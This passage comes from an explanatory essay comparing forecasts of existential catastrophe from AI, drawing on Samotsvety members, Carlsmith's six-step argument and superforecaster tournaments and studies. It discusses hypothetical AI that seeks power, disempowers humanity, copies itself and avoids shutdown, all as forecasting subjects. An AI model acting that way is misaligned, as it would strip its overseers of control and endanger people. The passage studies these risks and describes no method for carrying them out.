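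### From a model's answer to a final estimate

Sempere also distinguished between the probability a model gives and the probability a person should believe. For example, he might put his own assumptions into Ajeya Cotra's model of when transformative AI will arrive, then add more uncertainty to allow for faults in the model. He had what he called a weak impression that some of the people most worried about AI skip this second step.

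He proposed several ways for Samotsvety to divide up the question. The simplest asks whether AGI will be a big deal, whether it will then lead to problems, and whether those problems will be existential. Another starts with whether "we are right about this AGI stuff" at all. A third starts from a model's answer, and then asks how likely the model is to be roughly correct and what the risk is if it isn't. Written as a formula, this is:

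P(doom) = P(model right) × P(doom if right) + P(model wrong) × P(doom if wrong)

He didn't put numbers into any of these. For example, suppose a model gives a risk of 80% and has an even chance of being right, and the risk is 10% if it is wrong. The final estimate is then 45%. The simplest version has fewer steps than Carlsmith's, but it has a fault that Sempere himself complained of, since "a big deal" is a much rougher concept than an APS system.

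The formula also shows that doubting one's model is not enough to explain the gap between Sempere and Lifland. Someone who starts from Lifland's 35% and thinks there is an even chance that the reasoning behind it is wrong would still put the risk at 17.5%, even if they assumed no risk in the case where it is wrong. Lifland had kept the 35% after considering other people's estimates.

Unforeseen events add further uncertainty. Sempere thought most would delay AGI, as a pandemic or a nuclear war might by disrupting supply chains. He added that the higher a person's estimate, the more they should let such unknowns pull it towards 50%. That is a fair criticism of an estimate of 96%, like that of a person he had met at a social event, but it doesn't support his own estimate, because moving from 10% towards 50% would raise it.

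Sempere concluded that people who put the chance of living to see an AI catastrophe at 70% or more are probably wrong, as far as a probability can be wrong. He didn't think his lower figure made much practical difference. It made him slightly more concerned about other risks and keener on measures such as bunkers, which could protect against many kinds of disaster. He preferred the broader aim of getting humanity safely through the 21st century to a focus on AGI alone.

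### What he has said since

Sempere has since worked on Sentinel, a project that watches for large-scale catastrophes and publishes a weekly brief. His posts on Bluesky (Sempere, 2025) suggest he still distrusts much of the debate. In November 2025 he wrote that some people want a particular account of how AI becomes dangerous to be right so badly that they bend the evidence to fit it. In August he had said he would probably have to shift his career away from forecasting specific events.

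In September he mentioned a conversation about humans losing control to AI and remarked in passing that Paraguay "does not rule the world, and yet it does fine". The remark bears on the last of Carlsmith's steps, whether a permanent loss of power would be an existential catastrophe, which Carlsmith and Lifland both put at 95%. The comparison is reassuring only if powerful AI systems would leave humanity as much freedom as larger countries leave Paraguay, which misaligned systems might not do.

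None of these posts gives a probability, so Sempere may no longer hold the 10% he gave in 2023.

### How far apart the two men are

Lifland's 35% is 3.5 times Sempere's 10%, or about 5 times in odds. Both men also estimated the chance that sufficiently advanced AI would arrive, so the gap can be split into a difference over that chance and a difference over the risk if such AI does arrive. That risk is each man's overall estimate divided by his estimated chance of arrival.

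| Forecast | Such AI arrives | Catastrophe if it arrives | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith's six steps, by 2070 | 65% | 8% | 5% |
| Sempere, by 2070 | 40% | 25% | 10% |
| Lifland, by 2070 | 65% | 46% | 30% |
| Lifland, by 2100 | 80% | 44% | 35% |

Lifland's estimate for 2100 has twice Sempere's chance of such AI arriving and 1.75 times his risk if it arrives, which together make up the factor of 3.5. But it covers 30 more years, so Lifland's separate estimate for 2070, which also uses Carlsmith's definition of APS systems, is a fairer match. His overall figure for 2070 is 3 times Sempere's, with about 1.6 times the chance of arrival and 1.8 times the risk if it arrives. In both comparisons, roughly half of the disagreement is about whether such AI will be built by the forecast date.

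Sempere was more sceptical than Lifland, but he still thought APS systems would be about three times as dangerous as Carlsmith's original steps imply. His overall estimate was closer to Carlsmith's because he thought such systems were much less likely to arrive by 2070.

The 25% is less certain than it looks in the table, because Sempere never stated it and it assumes that the doom he had in mind could come only from APS systems built by 2070. He also called these systems "advanced-power-seeking", whereas Carlsmith's report leaves power-seeking out of the definition and adds it at a later step. If Sempere meant AI that seeks power, his 40% already includes some of the danger. His estimate of the chance that APS systems arrive, as Carlsmith defines them, would then be higher than 40%, the risk if they arrive would be lower than 25%, and more of his disagreement with Lifland would be about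 how dangerous the systems are.

Sempere didn't define doom either. Two of his proposed breakdowns end in human extinction, which is narrower than a takeover. In 2026 Lifland put the chance that a misaligned AI would kill everyone below 50%. Applying that to his 2022 estimate gives a risk of extinction by takeover below 17.5%, which is less than 1.75 times Sempere's 10%. This mixes views from different years, but it shows that much of the gap could come from the two men counting different outcomes.

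Sempere's 40% for APS systems by 2070 is also hard to reconcile with Samotsvety's forecasts from the same month, in which all eight members gave at least 44% for AGI by 2050. A machine that could pass the group's demanding Turing test would probably have most of what Carlsmith's definition of APS systems requires. Sempere may not have been one of the eight, or he may have understood APS systems to be something harder to build.

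The question of whether such AI will be built matters less as it comes closer. If both men became certain that it would be built, and changed nothing else, Sempere's estimate would be 25% and Lifland's about 45%. Their odds would then differ by a factor of about 2.5, half the factor between their published estimates.

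## What other forecasting studies show about the disagreement

Lifland treated skill at short-term forecasting as some guide to whose estimates of AI risk to trust. When a reader of the 2022 survey asked why he trusted Samotsvety's pooled forecast more than one from superforecasters, he cited results on ordinary questions. He, Sempere and Yagudin had taken three of the top four places on INFER's leaderboard, with no superforecaster above them. He had also disagreed in advance with two superforecaster forecasts. A few weeks before Russia invaded Ukraine, superforecasters gave an 84% chance that it would not invade, while Lifland gave 55%. During the Delta wave of COVID, superforecasters gave a 14% chance that new cases would pass 140,000 a day, and cases peaked at about 150,000.

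Other readers were only partly persuaded. One had found the Delta question easy at the time, and so suspected it was a poor sample of what superforecasters can do. Anyone can find two misses in a good group's record, and a fair comparison would choose the questions beforehand. Lifland agreed, but said superforecasters keep most of their forecasts private. A superforecaster in the same discussion admitted that they sometimes don't try as hard as they could, because they have little incentive to study every question deeply. Samotsvety's advantage may therefore come partly from effort, since its members spent weeks on Carlsmith's report. But all this evidence concerns events that were at most months away.

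Sempere was more doubtful that the skill carries over. In *Hurdles of using forecasting as a tool for making sense of AI progress* (Sempere, 2023), he listed slow feedback among the obstacles, and added that short-term forecasters may pick up habits that fail over longer periods, such as predicting that nothing will change. His example is a world with a 2% chance of a pandemic each year. For an average of 50 years, people who say 0% will have a better record than people who say 2%. If the pandemic comes in the fiftieth year, the people who said 2% end up only slightly ahead, with squared errors that add up to 0.98 rather than 1.00.

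Sempere had other worries. Yagudin knew of at least five working definitions of human-level AGI, and "disempowering humanity" is vaguer still. Some questions resolve too late for the answer to help anyone. A forecast of high risk may prompt people to reduce it, which makes the forecast hard to score. The choice of forecasters also affects the result. Samotsvety's members expected much more change from AI than the superforecasters in a large tournament did. Sempere still thought forecasting did about as well as other methods of thinking about AI's future.

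The tournament's organisers had similar doubts. Months before it began, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock wrote in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* (2022) that forecasting tournaments were "misaligned" with the goal of producing useful forecasts of existential risks.

### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how to improve forecasting, ran the tournament from June to October 2022 with 80 superforecasters and 89 experts. Participants wrote down their reasons, discussed them in teams and revised their forecasts. Nobody can pay people in 2022 for being right about 2100, so the organisers rewarded them for predicting one another's forecasts accurately, a method called reciprocal scoring. They also gave prizes for persuasive reasoning. The median forecasts for AI were these:

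| By 2100 | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| AI kills more than 10% of humanity within five years | 2.13% | 12% |
| AI causes human extinction | 0.38% | 3% |

Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) reported in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that after four months of discussion, neither side had materially changed the other's views.

The superforecasters' 2.13% and Samotsvety's 25% for takeover are forecasts of different events, so they don't directly contradict each other. The tournament defined a catastrophe as the death of at least 10% of the world's population within five years, according to 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*. An AI takeover that left most people alive would count toward Samotsvety's figure but not the tournament's. If people used an obedient AI to kill a billion others,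 that would count only toward the tournament's. Samotsvety's figure is also conditional on no catastrophe happening before APS-AI arrives.

The definitions probably don't explain the whole gap. If the superforecasters believed that only one in four AI takeovers would kill that many people, and that AI could kill that many only through a takeover, their 2.13% forecast would imply about an 8.5% chance of takeover. That is still only a third of Samotsvety's figure.

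The experts and superforecasters in the tournament differed in more than expertise. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Readers of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* noted that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters, so the experts who stayed may have been unusually open to strange ideas. The participants who best predicted other people's forecasts gave lower risk estimates, which some readers took as evidence for the superforecasters' view. But predicting other people's forecasts shows skill at judging opinion, and the low risk estimates could still be wrong.

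Estimates of small probabilities also depend on how the question is worded. In a separate survey of the public, the median estimate of extinction risk was 5% in one version and 1 in 15 million in another, which asked for odds and gave different examples. An Institute employee expected a smaller effect among tournament participants, but the tournament hadn't measured it.

### Eight weeks of argument

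In April and May 2023 the Institute tried to find out why the disagreement had persisted. For *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues recruited 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts who were concerned about AI. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the project, and other effective altruists had suggested the concerned experts. Over eight weeks the typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the typical concerned participant spent 31. Participants read background material and argued online and on video calls, and they could summarise each other's arguments well.

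The sceptics' median estimate of the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, while the concerned group's fell from 25% to 20%. The sceptics had little influence on that fall, since three of the six people who lowered their estimates attributed the change to the attention that politicians and the public had begun paying to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

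The participants also looked for "cruxes", questions that would mostly have an answer by 2030 and would change people's estimates for 2100. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being shut down. On average, learning the answer would narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical concerned participant from 22.7 percentage points to about 21.5. The concerned group's best questions were mostly about alignment research, while the sceptics' were about lethal technologies and real cases of AI seeking power. Both groups would also learn a lot from whether their own peers changed their minds.

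The groups agreed much more about the distant future. The sceptics gave a 90% chance, and the concerned group an 88% chance, that AI would outperform humans in over 95% of economically relevant fields by 2100. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the concerned group a 40% chance, of a severe outcome within the next thousand years, such as extinction, a halving of the population or widespread misery. But the concerned group expected AI to displace humans as the main force shaping the future by 2045, while the sceptics expected this by 2450.

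This agreement is partly because the thousand-year question covered much more than an existential catastrophe, but the longer period probably matters more. When the researchers asked about more than 60% of humanity dying within a five-year period before 2100, the medians were still far apart, at 1% and 32%.

Roughly half of the gap between Lifland's and Sempere's forecasts comes from whether they expect sufficiently advanced AI by the forecast date, which the study's sceptical and concerned groups hardly disputed. Sempere's forecast is also much closer to the concerned group's than to the sceptics'. In odds, his 10% for doom by 2070 is about 90 times the sceptics' final median, while the concerned group's 20% is only about twice his, although he may have defined doom more broadly than the study defined an existential catastrophe.

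That definition required either extinction or a collapse lasting at least a million years, with annual world output below $1 trillion or fewer than a million people alive. One commenter on the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement thought it covered only about a quarter of the AI takeovers they expected, since the economy might boom under an AI that kept some people alive. Another thought the sceptics' refusal to change their forecasts showed that the arguments were weak. Others replied that the researchers had chosen these superforecasters for their scepticism. That is a good reply for this study, but the tournament's superforecasters had not been chosen for scepticism, and they had barely changed their forecasts either.

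### Superforecasters on Carlsmith's six steps

The most direct comparison with Lifland comes from Good Judgment, which asked superforecasters to review Carlsmith's report and estimate the probability of each step in its argument. The superforecasters made their final forecasts in May 2023, and Carlsmith reported the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* (Carlsmith, 2023).

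| Step, by 2070 | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | Lifland |
|---|---|---|---|
| APS systems become possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 65% |
| Strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 90% |
| Much harder to build ones that don't seek power | 40% | 58% | 75% |
| Power-seeking causes over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 25% | 90% |
| Humanity permanently loses power | 40% | 5% | 80% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 95% |
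| Overall | 5% | 1% | 30% |

The superforecasters' first three figures multiply to 42%, close to Lifland's 44%. They agreed with him, far more than Carlsmith did, that people will want to build such systems and will struggle to make them safe. Their last three figures multiply to 0.5%, compared with his 68%, so nearly the whole disagreement is about whether people would contain the trouble once it started and whether losing power would be a catastrophe. The superforecasters' view of the later steps fits Sempere's suggestion that the dangers may first appear in limited forms, though he drew a much less reassuring conclusion from it.

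Their 1% is the median of their direct answers, while multiplying their medians for the six steps gives 0.2%. The gap between the two methods can be much larger in an individual forecast. When 21 superforecasters first made their forecasts separately in 2022, one gave six probabilities that multiply to 0.4% but an overall estimate of 15%. Another answered "20% or around 0%". Answers on the last step ranged from 0.1% to 100%. Carlsmith was less willing to defer to forecasters on that step because he thought it was largely a matter of ethics.

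He lowered his estimate only a little, because the written reviews hadn't persuaded him and he had already allowed for many thoughtful people being less worried than he was. He conceded that good forecasters may be best at weighing considerations, a skill that is hard to see in their written arguments.

Good Judgment also asked superforecasters a question close to one in Samotsvety's survey: if AGI exists by 2070, how likely is it that humanity will go extinct or lose much of its potential because AGI gets out of control by 2200? They said 6%. Samotsvety put the chance of any existential catastrophe from AI, given AGI by 2070, at 38%, and its five newcomers to effective altruism put it at 23%. Converted to odds, these forecasts are about ten and five times as high as the superforecasters'. Samotsvety's question was a little broader, but it did not depend on how many people die, so this gap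 is better evidence of a real disagreement than the one between 2.13% and 25%.

The same superforecasters gave a 40% chance of AGI by 2070. Superforecasters in the tournament had given 13% on a similar question a few months earlier, before ChatGPT and GPT-4 came out. Anyone who wants to defer to superforecasters therefore has to choose which group's forecast to use, and from what date.

### Who has been right about AI so far

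By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's 172 questions had answers. Superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025). On AI, both groups underestimated progress, and the superforecasters did so more:

| What happened | Superforecasters' probability | Experts' probability |
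|---|---|---|
| Score on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

Expecting fast progress was a mistake on green technology, where both groups were too optimistic, the experts more so. Direct air capture removed 0.01 million tonnes of carbon dioxide in 2024, while the median superforecaster had expected 0.32 million and the median expert 0.60 million. Individual forecasters in both groups also failed to beat a formula that predicted no change, partly because many questions were about unlikely events that didn't happen. Sempere had pointed out that a track record built on such questions rewards people for expecting nothing unusual.

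The Institute then checked whether forecasters' short-term accuracy was correlated with their estimates of long-term risk. The correlations were all close to zero. With 38 questions this is weak evidence, but it doesn't support using short-term accuracy to judge whose forecasts for 2100 are right.

Correcting the superforecasters' timelines wouldn't bring them near Lifland's estimate either. If they became certain of the first three of Carlsmith's steps and left the rest unchanged, their estimate would rise from 1% to about 2.4%.

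Their timelines have moved. The Institute now runs a regular panel of experts and superforecasters, and its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May of that year. The survey defined AGI as a commercial system that, in every mainly non-physical occupation, outperforms 90th-percentile professionals on at least 90% of their non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour. Both groups gave a median 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that such a system exists. Conditional on that happening, the median date was 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters.

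The superforecasters' two medians together imply roughly a 40% chance by 2047. In 2023 Sempere gave 40% to APS systems by 2070. Lifland, whose median for AGI was by then in the first half of the 2030s, still expected it much sooner than the panel did. Over nine months, the superforecasters also raised their estimate of how much AI will matter by 2040 about twice as much as the experts did, and the two groups now nearly agree.

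Even recent forecasts can quickly become outdated. When the Forecasting Research Institute's survey opened in April, the longest software tasks that AI could complete with 80% success took a human expert about 1.5 hours. The median expert expected this time to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, and the median superforecaster expected 3.5 hours. Before the survey closed in May, METR measured 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

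All of this evidence is about when powerful AI will arrive. People who expected it too late may still be right that society would contain it, and no forecasting question that has resolved so far tests that belief.

### Whether such probabilities are usable

Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that governments should not rely on any of these numbers. Insurers can estimate a driver's risk from the records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids using physics and a record of small impacts. But nothing similar enough to human extinction by AI has ever happened, and no comparable theory covers AI. That leaves only the forecaster's judgement, and a government that restricts people's freedom on that basis can't justify it to them.

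They add that a track record can't show whether a forecaster is reliable on tiny risks, because overestimating them barely worsens the forecaster's score. For example, one forecaster might always give the true probability, while another does the same but never goes below 1%. If the two answered different sets of questions, with true probabilities spread evenly from 0 to 100%, it would take about a trillion questions to tell reliably from their Brier scores which one was better.

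That number depends heavily on the set-up. If both forecasters answer the same questions, most of the noise cancels out, and roughly 80,000 questions would be enough. If all the questions concern events with less than a 1% chance, it takes about a thousand. This is still more than anyone has, so the argument does apply to a dispute between 0.1% and one in a million. It is weak against Lifland and Sempere, whose estimates are not tiny. For events with a true probability of 10%, about 16 questions would usually be enough to tell a forecaster who says 10% from one who says 35%. But nobody can write 16 questions that resemble AI takeover, and on this point Narayanan and Kapoor have a strong argument.

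Molly Hickman replied to them in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). She was one of the eleven forecasters in Samotsvety's 2022 survey and had worked at the Forecasting Research Institute. She argued that everyone makes claims about the future, that words such as "negligible" only hide the disagreement, and that numbers let people say in advance what would change their minds. In her example, someone puts AI risk at one in a million, gives a huge AI-enabled cyberattack a 1% chance, and would raise that risk estimate to one in a thousand if the attack happened.

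Those figures can't all be right. A 1% chance of moving to one in a thousand already implies a risk of at least one in 100,000, ten times the person's starting estimate. The mistake supports her case, because nobody could have caught it if she had written "very unlikely" each time. But consistent numbers can still be wrong, and her reply doesn't include the missing evidence.

The best reply to Narayanan and Kapoor's essay came from a reader who said that uncertainty about the risk weakens arguments against restrictions as well as arguments for them. Narayanan and Kapoor also claim that restricting AI development is unnecessary and would probably increase the risk, but it is hard to see how they know this if nobody can estimate the risk. They want policies that help even if the risk is negligible, and the reader asked why policies shouldn't also have to help if the risk is high. Narayanan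 and Kapoor put the burden of proof on whoever wants to limit people's freedom, which is a reasonable principle for a government but doesn't reduce the risk.

Some decisions also depend less on the exact figure than one might expect from the argument over it. One sceptic in the 2023 study wrote that "for us a 1% risk is a high risk". When the tournament's organisers asked how to divide an extra $10,000 among efforts to prevent different catastrophes, superforecasters and experts both gave the largest share to AI, although the experts put the probability of extinction eight times as high. A ban on training larger models would cost far more than that, and the difference between 1% and 35% could matter a great deal in deciding whether to impose one.
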